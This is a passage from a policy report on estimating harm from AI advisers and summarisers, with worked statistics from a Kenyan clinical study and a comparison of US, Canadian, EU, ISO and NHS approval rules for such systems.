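| 60 and over | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the whole sample, cases of reduced risk outnumbered harmful adoptions by 118 to 67, but among patients aged 40 to 59 the two counts were about equal. The system's advice was harmful only slightly more often for this group than for younger adults (10% vs. 8%), but clinicians adopted 13 of the 15 harmful responses, compared with 25 of 56 for younger adults. These numbers are small, and reviewers may have counted some unchanged notes as adoption, but the results still justify a larger sample of older patients. The study provides little evidence about people over 60, because a true rate of harmful responses as high as 19% could still produce none in 14 encounters.

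### A forecast from the Kenyan figures

Applying the sample's rates of harmful responses (115 in 1,469) and adoption (67 in 115) to all 36,670 uses over the three months gives the estimated number of harmful adoptions:

$$36{,}670 \times \frac{115}{1{,}469} \times \frac{67}{115} \approx 1{,}670$$

Sampling error alone puts this between about 1,300 and 2,100.

Nobody measured how many of these errors a later check caught, for example when a pharmacist refused to dispense a drug. But the follow-up looked for injuries to patients, so an error caught by a pharmacist already counts as a case without harm. The assessor should set $m$ to 1 to avoid counting the same safeguard twice.

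The remaining term is the chance of harm once a clinician has adopted the advice. Follow-up found no injuries among the 67, so the assessor needs the highest risk reasonably compatible with that result.

If each adoption has a chance $h$ of injuring the patient, and the cases are independent, the chance that all $n$ patients escape injury is $(1-h)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $h$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

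$$(1-h)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 67 patients, the bound is 4.4%. Applied to 1,670 adoptions, it gives about 73 injured patients in three months. The study is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0 to about 73 injured patients.

The paper does not split the 67 adoptions by severity. If clinicians adopted major and minor errors at the same rate, the forecast would look like this:

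| | Major concerns | Minor concerns | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses in the sample | 37 | 78 | 115 |
| Adopted | 22 | 45 | 67 |
| Adoptions over 36,670 uses | 550 | 1,120 | 1,670 |
| Upper bound on harm per adoption | 12.7% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Upper bound on patients harmed | 70 | 72 | 73 |

The bounds for the two grades add up to 142, almost twice the bound for all cases. Each bound allows for the chance that its own small group understated the true figure, and it is unlikely that both groups did so by that much. The split between the grades is also a guess, since the number of major adoptions could be anywhere from 0 to 37. The panel's ratings are published, so an assessor could count the major adoptions instead of guessing.

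The forecast depends on several other assumptions:

- Clinicians could choose among four prompts, and the study sampled only the one that asked for a comprehensive consultation. The total of 36,670 covers all four, including one that only commented on the quality of the notes and probably gave less harmful advice.
- Some clinicians consulted the system more than once about a patient. The panel reviewed only the first response and left out 411 later ones.
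- The bound treats all 67 patients as properly followed up. If the clinics had useful records for only 27 of them, or 40%, the bound would rise to 10.5%, or about 175 patients.
- The cases may not be independent, because one careless clinician could account for several adoptions. That would widen the range.

### How many clean cases are enough

For small risks, the bound has a convenient approximation. Taking logarithms of $(1-h)^n = 0.05$ gives $n \ln(1-h) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $h$ is small, $\ln(1-h)$ is close to $-h$, so:

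$$h \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, if an event occurs in none of $n$ cases, the 95% upper bound on its risk is about $3/n$. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug-safety staff to use the rule when a suspected side effect has not appeared in trials, and it also works for subgroups. It is a poor approximation below about 30 cases, where the exact formula is better.

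To claim with 95% confidence that severe harm occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, an assessor needs about 3,000 cases with no severe harm. For 99% confidence, the assessor needs about 4,600. If one severe harm occurs, the assessor needs about 4,750 cases in total, with no second severe harm, to make the claim with 95% confidence.

The number of uses needed depends on what counts as a case. If the claim is about uses of the Kenyan adviser, 3,000 uses with complete follow-up would be enough. If it is about adopted harmful advice, the clinics would need 3,000 cases of it, which would take about 66,000 uses at the observed rate, or more than five months at the 2024 pace.

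A record with no injuries is also good evidence of safety only if the search would have found them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. If the clinics' follow-up detects only half of all injuries, the clinics need twice as many cases with no detected injury to support the same conclusion.

In many services, people get ill or lose their homes for reasons unrelated to the system's output, so no sample of cases will be entirely free of harm. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients, enough to show that the rate of liver problems was below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But the researchers expected some liver problems in these patients, so they added comparison groups.

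### Harm caused, prevented and unavoidable

A comparison with the same cases handled without the system separates harm the system causes, harm it prevents, and harm that would have happened anyway. The dermatology experiment gives an example, with the physicians' first answers as the baseline:

| | Wrong with advice | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right without advice | 23 (caused) | 498 (unaffected) |
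| Wrong without advice | 105 (would have happened anyway) | 110 (prevented) |

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) defines the harm of decision support in the same way, so harm can occur only when the expert alone would have been right. By this definition, the advice harmed 23 of 521 decisions, or 4.4%.

The formula at the start of this section counts every harm that follows a wrong output, including harm that would have happened anyway. To isolate the harm the tool causes, the benefits agency should replace the 40% adoption rate with the increase in the share of wrong decisions, compared with caseworkers who have no summary. If that increase is 15 percentage points, the tool causes 30 of the 80 wrongly stopped payments.

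A randomised trial measures harm caused minus harm prevented, but cannot separate the two. In the 2025 trial by Agweyu and colleagues, 3.0 patients per 1,000 died or went into hospital in the group with the adviser, compared with 3.7 per 1,000 in the control group. At face value, the adviser prevented 0.7 more of these events per 1,000 than it caused. It might have caused none and prevented 0.7, or caused 2 and prevented 2.7. The net effect is also very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.30 to 1.94, corresponds to a range from about 2.6 fewer events per 1,000 to about 3.4 more.

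In the Nigerian study, an average near zero concealed changes in both directions. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the model's feedback. The physicians, who did not know which plan was which, preferred the unassisted plan for 14% to 26% of patients, depending on the measure, and the assisted plan for only slightly more. They also tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly, so some of these preferences are noise rather than evidence of harm. The laboratory results are clearer. The feedback removed some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

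The result also depends on who compares the plans. Academic physicians judged both plans for 59 of the patients from the written notes, and found that the share with errors was 16 percentage points lower for the assisted plans. The physicians who had met those patients found it only 4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about long-term risks, or that the local physicians knew better what each patient would manage to do.

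A language model can reduce the total number of errors while introducing new ones. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, describes a study in which cardiologists made errors in 24% of assessments without a language model and 13% with one, although in 6.5% of cases the model's output contained invented information likely to matter clinically. An assessor needs both the error totals and the rate of inventions to see that the tool is useful but has a fault worth fixing.

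### The counterfactual account of harm

These comparisons rest on a philosophical theory, the *counterfactual account*, which says that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, refined an influential version that he had developed for criminal law. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the idea into mathematics. They compare a person's actual outcome with the outcome under a default action, such as giving no treatment, and measure how good each is for that person as a utility, $U$:

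$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\right]$$

$$\text{benefit} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ U_{\text{actual}} - U_{\text{default}})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything that might happen. Benefit minus harm equals the net effect that a trial would measure.

One example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, so half of the remaining 40% die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate. But half of the people killed by the second treatment would have survived without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first harms none. Because the survival rates are the same, distinguishing the two treatments requires knowing how each one works.

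The counterfactual account of harm has trouble with *preemption*, where one cause produces a loss before another would have. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) says that philosophers often regard this as the most important challenge to the account. Feinberg discusses a boy who falls from a cliff towards certain death and touches a wire that an electric company has negligently left live. The shock kills him about a second before he would have hit the rocks. On the counterfactual account, the company deprived him of about one second of life. Feinberg accepts that this greatly reduces the gravity of the harm, but many people would say that the company killed him.

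The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. A caseworker stops a payment because of a faulty summary. If she had not, the fraud-detection program would have stopped it that afternoon on equally bad grounds. The claimant is no worse off because of the summary, so on this account the summary did not harm her. The but-for test of causation fails in the same way when either of two grounds would have been enough for the decision.

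*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) addresses this problem with a test for causation that can hold some facts fixed while changing the suspected cause. The fraud program did not stop the payment. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the faulty summary, the payment continues, so the summary caused the loss. The loss also counts as harm if the claimant ended up below a *default*, a level of well-being chosen as the standard of comparison.

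People can disagree about the default, which Beckers and colleagues consider a strength of their definition. In one of their examples, a system reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do, but it misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family's default is what a doctor would have done for that patient. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant.

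In a footnote, Feinberg suggests a third standard, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had acted as he should have. This could make a large difference in Kenya, where reviewers found a safety concern in 37% of the clinicians' first notes. An adviser that fails to correct a dangerous prescription has caused no harm compared with current practice, but the clinic has harmed the patient compared with competent care, whether or not it used an adviser. An assessment should use current practice to estimate the effect of introducing the system, and also report the gap from competent care, because almost any system could look safe if it were compared only with a badly run service.

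Some philosophers make a more radical objection, that there is often no fact about what would have happened. *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* (Pitcovski and Peet, 2022) argues that if physical processes involve chance, the standard way of answering "what if" questions leaves the value of any event for a person wildly indeterminate. Wingårdh, in a paper summarised in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), argues that this kind of indeterminacy affects most ordinary cases of harm. The objection is more of a problem for an individual seeking compensation than for a forecast, which needs only the rates of harm in comparable groups with and without the system.

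### Whether benefits can offset harms

If a system prevents more harm than it causes, the harm it causes may still fall on different people from those it protects. One view is that only the total matters. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek criticises the standard version of this view, which holds that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Refusing to use a useful system also harms people, such as patients whose dangerous prescriptions nobody corrects. Their injuries are as real as those caused by bad advice, though the victims are harder to identify.

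The opposing position is that a person who loses her home because of a faulty summary gains nothing when other claimants receive better decisions. Medicine's principle of "first, do no harm" likewise puts the duty not to injure patients above the duty to help them. In its strictest form, the principle would rule out almost all treatments, since nearly all of them injure somebody.

Richens and colleagues provide a way to express positions in between. They subtract an extra penalty for harm, $\lambda$, from the utility:

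$$V = U - \lambda \times \text{harm}$$

A harm and an equal benefit cancel out when the penalty $\lambda$ is 0, and the harm counts twice as much as the benefit when $\lambda$ is 1. Any $\lambda$ above zero favours the treatment that causes no deaths.

An assessor can also calculate how heavily someone would have to weigh harm before rejecting the system. With 118 reduced risks and 67 harmful adoptions, the Kenyan adviser's harms outweigh its benefits once a harm counts more than 1.8 times as much as a benefit. Counting only the 67 risks that were fully removed and the 25 cases in which clinicians fully adopted harmful advice raises this threshold to 2.7. Both ratios assume that all the risks are equally severe and that the adviser was responsible for every change. Even so, an official can use them to see how much the choice depends on values.

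Offsetting is easiest to defend when everyone faces roughly the same chances of benefit and harm, because each person can then expect to gain. It is much harder to defend when the people who lose out belong to a recognisable group. If the pattern in the Kenyan age table is real, patients aged 40 to 59 bear a risk mainly for the benefit of younger people. The clinics could protect that age group and keep most of the benefit by requiring a second opinion for those patients, and the case for offsetting is weak as long as such a cheap change is available.

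### Which unknown matters most

A *sensitivity analysis* varies the uncertain terms to measure how much the forecast changes. If 1% of harmful adoptions injure the patient, which is a guess within the range consistent with the study, the forecast for the Kenyan adviser is about 17 injured patients in three months. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time while keeping the others at their central values.

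| Term | Low value | High value | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 2.5% (major concerns only) | 9.3% (upper confidence limit) | 5 to 20 |
| Adoption | 22% (full adoption only) | 77% (red alerts followed at least partly in the 2025 trial) | 6 to 22 |
| Missed by a later check | 50% (a new check that catches half) | 100% (no new check) | 8 to 17 |
| Harm once acted on | 0.1% (guess) | 4.4% (upper bound) | 2 to 73 |

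The forecast depends most, by far, on the chance that an incorrect output harms a patient once someone acts on it. Suppose an official would accept up to one injury per 1,000 uses, or about 37 injured patients. No other term can push the forecast above that limit by itself, and even setting the first three terms to their high values raises it to only 26. Paying physicians to rate another thousand outputs would therefore do little to settle whether harm would exceed the limit unless someone also followed up the patients.

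The clinics would need about 137 cases in which a clinician adopted harmful advice and follow-up found no injury to bring the upper bound below 37 patients. They have 67 so far, if follow-up was complete. The easiest next step is to phone each new patient whose clinician adopted harmful advice, calling once after two weeks and again after a few months.

Changing one term at a time can miss terms that rise together. For example, frail patients may both get more harmful advice and suffer more from it. The assessor should therefore also run the whole calculation for each at-risk group, using values measured in that group where possible.

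The most important unknown will differ between systems. A wrongly stopped payment almost always costs the claimant money, so the benefits agency knows the last term for moderate harm without any follow-up. Suppose it is less sure of the other terms and estimates that 1.5% to 3% of summaries omit a vital report, caseworkers act on 29% to 51% of the omissions, and the phone call misses 10% to 90% of the errors. The forecast of 80 stopped payments becomes 60 to 120 if only the omission rate varies, 58 to 102 if only the adoption rate varies, and 16 to 144 if only the phone call's miss rate varies. The phone call produces the widest range, so the agency should test it first, by calling claimants whose disability it already knows about and counting how often the conversation reveals it.

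## What impact assessment is for, and what approval rules require

The benefits agency now has a forecast of about 80 wrongly stopped payments a year. Someone has to decide whether that number is acceptable, and they will use the impact assessment to do so.

The main purpose of an impact assessment is to decide whether the use should go ahead. For that, the assessor has to compare the tool with the way the agency works now. The assessment also sets conditions, such as a phone call before every stop. If the assessor assumes in the forecast that the call catches half of the errors, they should write that down so that anyone can check it later.

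Another purpose of impact assessment is to name the person who accepts the residual risk. West Midlands Police had no such person for Copilot. Having to sign for the risk gives the person accepting it a reason to find out what it is, although the signature itself does not make the system safer.

The assessment should also give affected people statements they can contest. The claimant never sees the summary of her file, but if the agency publishes its assessment, the charity helping with her appeal can read that the agency phones every claimant before stopping payments, and object that nobody phoned her.

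Most of the official rules require a document and a responsible person, but far fewer require anyone to find out what happened to the people affected by a wrong output.

### US federal agencies

The main rule for the US government is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as M-25-21. It was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run. The memorandum's strictest requirements apply to *high-impact* uses, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services.

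OMB lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers, and deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit. The summariser would therefore be presumed high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to its chief AI officer why the tool doesn't meet the definition. The officer can reverse that finding at any time.

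Before using a high-impact system, the agency has to test it in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". An agency that can't inspect the model, as is usual when it buys a language model, must query it and observe the outputs, or have the vendor run the agency's test data through it. Such a test could show that the summary omits page 52, but not whether a caseworker would notice the omission.

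The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the expected benefit compared with existing processes, the quality of the data, the costs, the schedule for reassessment, and the potential effects on privacy and civil rights of using or not using the AI. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs.

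OMB wants this official to be at the lowest appropriate level, and preferably accountable for the program's results. This is reasonable because the head of the benefits program knows the work and can change it. But that person also gets credit for a shorter queue, even if errors harm claimants. The main protection against this conflict of interest is the internal reviewer, who works for the same agency.

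Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for adverse impacts, train its users, provide suitable human oversight, take feedback, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. If the agency can't comply, it must safely stop using the AI. These rules don't require the agency to trace a particular wrong output to the person it affected. An agency could plausibly satisfy the monitoring rule by scoring a sample of summaries every few months, without looking at any decisions that followed from them.

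There are several ways around the requirements:

- A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year.
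- The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow the high-impact rules.

Of these exemptions, the one for pilots matters most for downstream harm, because a pilot can use real cases. Losing an allowance in a small pilot harms a claimant as much as losing it after the full rollout.

Agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, and summaries of their waivers and of their findings that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. They don't have to publish the impact assessments. The claimant's charity could therefore learn that the summariser exists, but not what the agency assumed about the phone call.

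Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses complied with M-25-21. The White House list of memoranda showed no replacement for it in July 2026. The one relevant addition is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers the purchase of language models. Its principles include truthfulness, and by 11 March 2026 agencies had to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. A caseworker who spots a false sentence should therefore have somewhere to report it. This newer memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

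### When a summary is a principal basis

Whether most of these safeguards apply to a summariser depends on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, interpreted the term for hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). An AI summary of an applicant's documents is generally not a principal basis if it refers back to those documents and the deciding official independently reviews the record and bases the decision on that record. If officials in practice approve the outputs without such a review, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure.

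OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a system. Exemption depends on what "in fact supplies the justification" for the decision. OPM wants agencies to give the official access to the documents and to check the AI's accuracy on samples, paying particular attention to findings that would remove an applicant.

The aim was to encourage agencies that OPM's chief information officer, Starr, called "overly cautious". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) also quotes Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who welcomes the clearer instructions but worries that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as high-impact. Anex-Ries gives the evaluation of individual applicants as an example. Several agencies had already used similar reasoning in their inventories, concluding that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't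 directly make the decision.

OPM's reasoning is convincing for some tasks but much less so for summaries of long files. When AI drafts a job announcement, any mistake is in the text itself, and the official reviewing it knows the job and must check the text against published standards. Suppose the benefits agency applied the same reasoning to a caseworker who stops a payment after reading an AI summary. Her decision letter says that the claimant missed two appointments and cites page 12, which records them. Her reasons are true and come from the original file, so the letter looks like independent judgement. But she stopped the payment because the summary didn't point her to page 52 and she never read it. A reviewer couldn't tell this from the letter, because a written justification gives only the evidence that supports the decision.

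An agency that claims both the exemption and the time savings should have to show how it gets both, because a caseworker who reads the whole file independently saves little time.

An agency also classifies a use before testing it. If it decides from the planned workflow that the use is not high-impact, it is exempt from the testing and monitoring that might have shown that staff follow the summaries. It could avoid this problem by first running the experiment with faulty summaries on closed files. If caseworkers with a faulty summary reach the right decision much less often than those with the file alone, the summary is a principal basis for their decisions.

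### Authorising the computer system

A US agency needs a separate approval, called an *authorisation to operate*, for the computer system itself. OMB says that accepting the risk of an AI use does not replace this approval.

The procedure follows standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agency seeking approval grades how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Each of the three gets a grade of low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, or high for severe or catastrophic harm, and the highest grade sets the level for the whole system. That level determines a starting set of security controls, which assessors then test. A senior *authorising official* reads the test results and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them, then accepts or rejects the remaining risk.

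An assessor of downstream harm could usefully copy much of this, especially the dated list of weaknesses. But the authorisation itself provides almost no evidence about wrong outputs. *Integrity* here means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed information. When the summariser omits the disability report, page 52 is still intact, the system is online and no intruder has seen the file, so the security controls could all work while claimants lose their income.

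The levels can also be misleading, because a system rated "low-impact" for security purposes, meaning a breach would do limited damage, could still give advice that is high-impact under M-25-21.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada regulates decision support much more directly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system used for an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, including technology that only assists a human's judgement. A tool that summarises benefit files is therefore covered even if the caseworker reads every page. The directive applies only to systems in production, so those in a test environment are excluded.

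Veterans Affairs Canada's Claim Summary Tool shows the difference from OPM's approach. The tool organises medical and service records for staff who decide on veterans' disability benefits. The department stresses that the tool does not make decisions or determine eligibility, but it still had to assess the tool. The public catalogue dates the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) to 17 February.

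The assessment takes the form of an online questionnaire. In the version described by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and 41 questions about mitigation carry up to 77. The risk points make up the *raw impact score*. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score:

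$$\text{current score} = \begin{cases} 0.85 \times \text{raw score} & \text{if mitigation} \geq 0.8 \times 77 \\ \text{raw score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. In one Government of Canada assessment, made with an older version of the questionnaire, the deduction lowered a raw score of 54 to a current score of 46.

| Level | Score | Impact | Approval to operate (2024 text) |
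|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to none | None specified |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | None specified |
| III | 51–75% | High | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Other duties increase with the level. From Level II, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The directive also requires every department to develop a process for monitoring outcomes and to tell people how to challenge a decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring. A department should therefore take its exact duties from the amended text.

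The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final results. It must update the results on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Giving the summaries to the housing team, for example, would require an update.

Canada publishes more about its impact assessments than the United States does. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, about a machine-learning system for employment insurance, is 20 pages long and lists the answers with their points. Outsiders can therefore dispute individual answers as well as the overall conclusion.

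### Scoring the benefits summariser

The number of points depends on the exact answers, but a rough score for each area is enough to find the likely level. The estimates below are judgements about each area as a whole, and assume a purchased language model, medical evidence in most files and a caseworker who makes the final decision.

| Area | Main reasons for the score | Estimate | Plausible range | Maximum |
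|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Many claimants have disabilities | 13 | 10–16 | 22 |
| System | Outside developer; output goes straight into a decision | 9 | 6–11 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Hard to explain why the model selects some facts and omits others | 8 | 6–11 | 15 |
| Decision | Concerns social assistance | 2 | 1–3 | 8 |
| Impact | Loss of income, possibly of a home | 27 | 20–34 | 52 |
| Data | Sensitive personal records from many sources | 29 | 22–36 | 55 |
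| **Total** | | **88** | **65–111** | **169** |

A raw score of 88 is 52% of the maximum, which puts the summariser just inside Level III. The range runs from 38% to 66%, so it could also be Level II, but Levels I and IV look very unlikely.

The summariser would drop to Level II if the agency earned at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, because it would then qualify for a deduction that lowers the summariser's score to 74.8, or 44%. With 61 points, the score would stay at 52%. The deduction would move any raw score between about 86 and 100 across the same boundary.

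Under the 2024 text, that single point would remove the need for the deputy head's approval and for a human to make the final decision. The point might have nothing to do with wrong summaries, because the mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department can earn points for a privacy assessment, for example, even if it doesn't prevent any payments from being wrongly stopped. Audit trails do make errors easier to trace, and a good appeal process can restore a payment, but the deduction is 15% regardless of what the measures achieve.

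The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to an impact assessment question to select the option with the lowest score. A department that has never investigated a risk can therefore receive a lower impact level than one that investigated and found a problem. An assessor can guard against this by scoring every unknown answer at both the lowest and the highest option and reporting both resulting levels.

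The questionnaire is still useful for its intended purpose of quickly sorting projects by how much scrutiny they need, but it doesn't estimate harm. If the agency halved the summariser's omission rate, most of the score would stay the same, because the decision would still be about social assistance, the files would still contain medical records and a stopped payment would be just as hard to reverse. The official deciding on approval needs the forecast of 80 stopped payments as well as the level.

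### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 starts from a list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or revoke them, and systems that help examine asylum applications.

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does only a preparatory task. The Act's preamble gives the example of file-handling software that indexes, searches and processes text. A developer could argue that the benefits summariser is software of this kind, but the argument is weak if caseworkers decide from the summary, because the exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. The exemption also does not apply if the system *profiles* people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as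 their health, reliability or economic situation. A summary that describes a claimant as unreliable comes close to profiling. A developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market.

For a high-risk system, the developer must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The process covers foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The developer must judge the residual risk acceptable. The design must also let the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias. For a benefits system, the developer checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, without approval from an outside body.

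Public bodies that deploy such a system, and private companies that provide public services with one, must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first use. Lenders and life and health insurers must do the same for certain systems. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, which specific harms they could suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve the use. Public authorities enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, but the entries for policing, migration and asylum are not open to the public.

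The Act comes closer than the American and Canadian rules to requiring someone to trace errors to outcomes. A developer must report a *serious incident*, which includes cases where the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. It must also investigate the incident, and the reporting deadline depends partly on when it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. But someone must first notice the incident, and the developer may never learn that a claimant lost her allowance.

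Most of these duties are not yet in effect. They were due to apply to listed uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agency could therefore introduce a summariser in early 2027, months before it has to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

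### An international standard

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025 by the two main international standards bodies, is voluntary guidance on carrying out an impact assessment. It is useful to an organisation that has no official questionnaire, or whose questionnaire leaves out too much.

The first part covers the process, in which an organisation decides when to assess, who is responsible, which uses are sensitive enough to need closer scrutiny, who approves the result and when to review it. The second part lists what to document, including the data, the model, the place of use, the people affected and the likely benefits and harms. The list also includes system failures and foreseeable misuse, so the maps and failure tables in a harm assessment fit easily into this documentation.

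The standard sets no acceptable level of risk and gives no regulator a role. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does set requirements that an outside auditor can certify an organisation against, including having a process for assessing impacts. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has such a process, but it doesn't establish that any particular system is safe.

### Safety cases in the English health service

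Two linked standards apply to health software in England, DCB0129 for the developer and DCB0160 for the hospital or other organisation that deploys the software. The 2018 editions centre on a *hazard log*, which lists the ways the software could contribute to patient harm, and a *safety case*, which sets out the argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose an English clinic wanted an AI adviser like the one in Nairobi. Its hazard log might include an entry like this for a missed pregnancy test:

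| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Advice on abdominal pain omits a pregnancy test |
| Cause | Notes don't mention that the patient could be pregnant |
| Effect | Clinician misses an ectopic pregnancy, and the patient bleeds internally |
| Existing control | Clinician's own training |
| Further control | Record system prompts for a test before the visit can end |
| Evidence | Trial of the prompt on past cases |

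The developer and the deployer each rate the severity and likelihood of their hazards, before and after controls are applied. The guidance suggests five grades each for severity and likelihood, and a grid that converts every combination into a rating from 1 to 5. The grid avoids the risk priority number's mistake of multiplying ranks, but people still have to judge which rating each combination should get.

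Each organisation must appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician trained in risk management, who oversees the work and approves the safety case. Senior management then authorises the release or deployment and accepts the residual risk. Requiring this of both the developer and the clinic is a strength, because the developer knows how the model fails and the clinic knows whether anyone has time to check its outputs. The developer passes its safety case to the clinic but does not have to publish it.

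These standards come closest to the method of mapping errors in advance, since they require every hazard to be linked to an effect on a patient. They also require a record of safety incidents once the software is in use. That record can still be incomplete, and it relies on staff recognising that the software played a part. If a clinician misses an ectopic pregnancy, the incident may well be recorded as the clinician's error, with no mention of what the software left out.

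NHS England had both standards under review in 2025, so an assessor should check for a newer edition before relying on the details.

### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
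- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. The FDA also considers how much time the doctor has, since in an emergency there may be no time to review the basis for a recommendation. A developer can describe how a language model works in general and attach sources to its advice, but can't reliably explain why it produced a particular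 sentence.

The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and made it somewhat more lenient. The earlier version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

If the software is a device, the developer usually needs the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it, although some low-risk types are exempt. The developer must then report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. If the software meets all four conditions, these requirements don't apply, and any further checks are up to the developer and the hospital.

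The reasoning is similar to OPM's. Software gets lighter treatment because a professional can check it, even though nobody has to show that professionals do. Citations help software qualify for the exemption, but the dermatology experiment suggested they may also make its errors more persuasive. The condition also barely covers omissions. A doctor can review the basis for a recommended drug, but when the software fails to suggest a pregnancy test, there is no recommendation to review.

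### The regimes compared

The approvals for Canada follow the 2024 text of the directive, and the EU duties apply from the postponed dates.

| Regime | What triggers it | Who assesses | Who approves | Must errors be traced to outcomes? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Agency, with an internal reviewer | Agency official who accepts the risk | No, but the agency monitors for adverse impacts | AI inventory; summaries of waivers and exemptions |
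| US security authorisation | Federal computer system | Security assessors | Authorising official | No | Usually very little |
| Canada's directive | System makes or supports an administrative decision | Department, with expert review from Level II | Deputy head at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV | No, but the department monitors outcomes | Questionnaire results; expert review or a summary |
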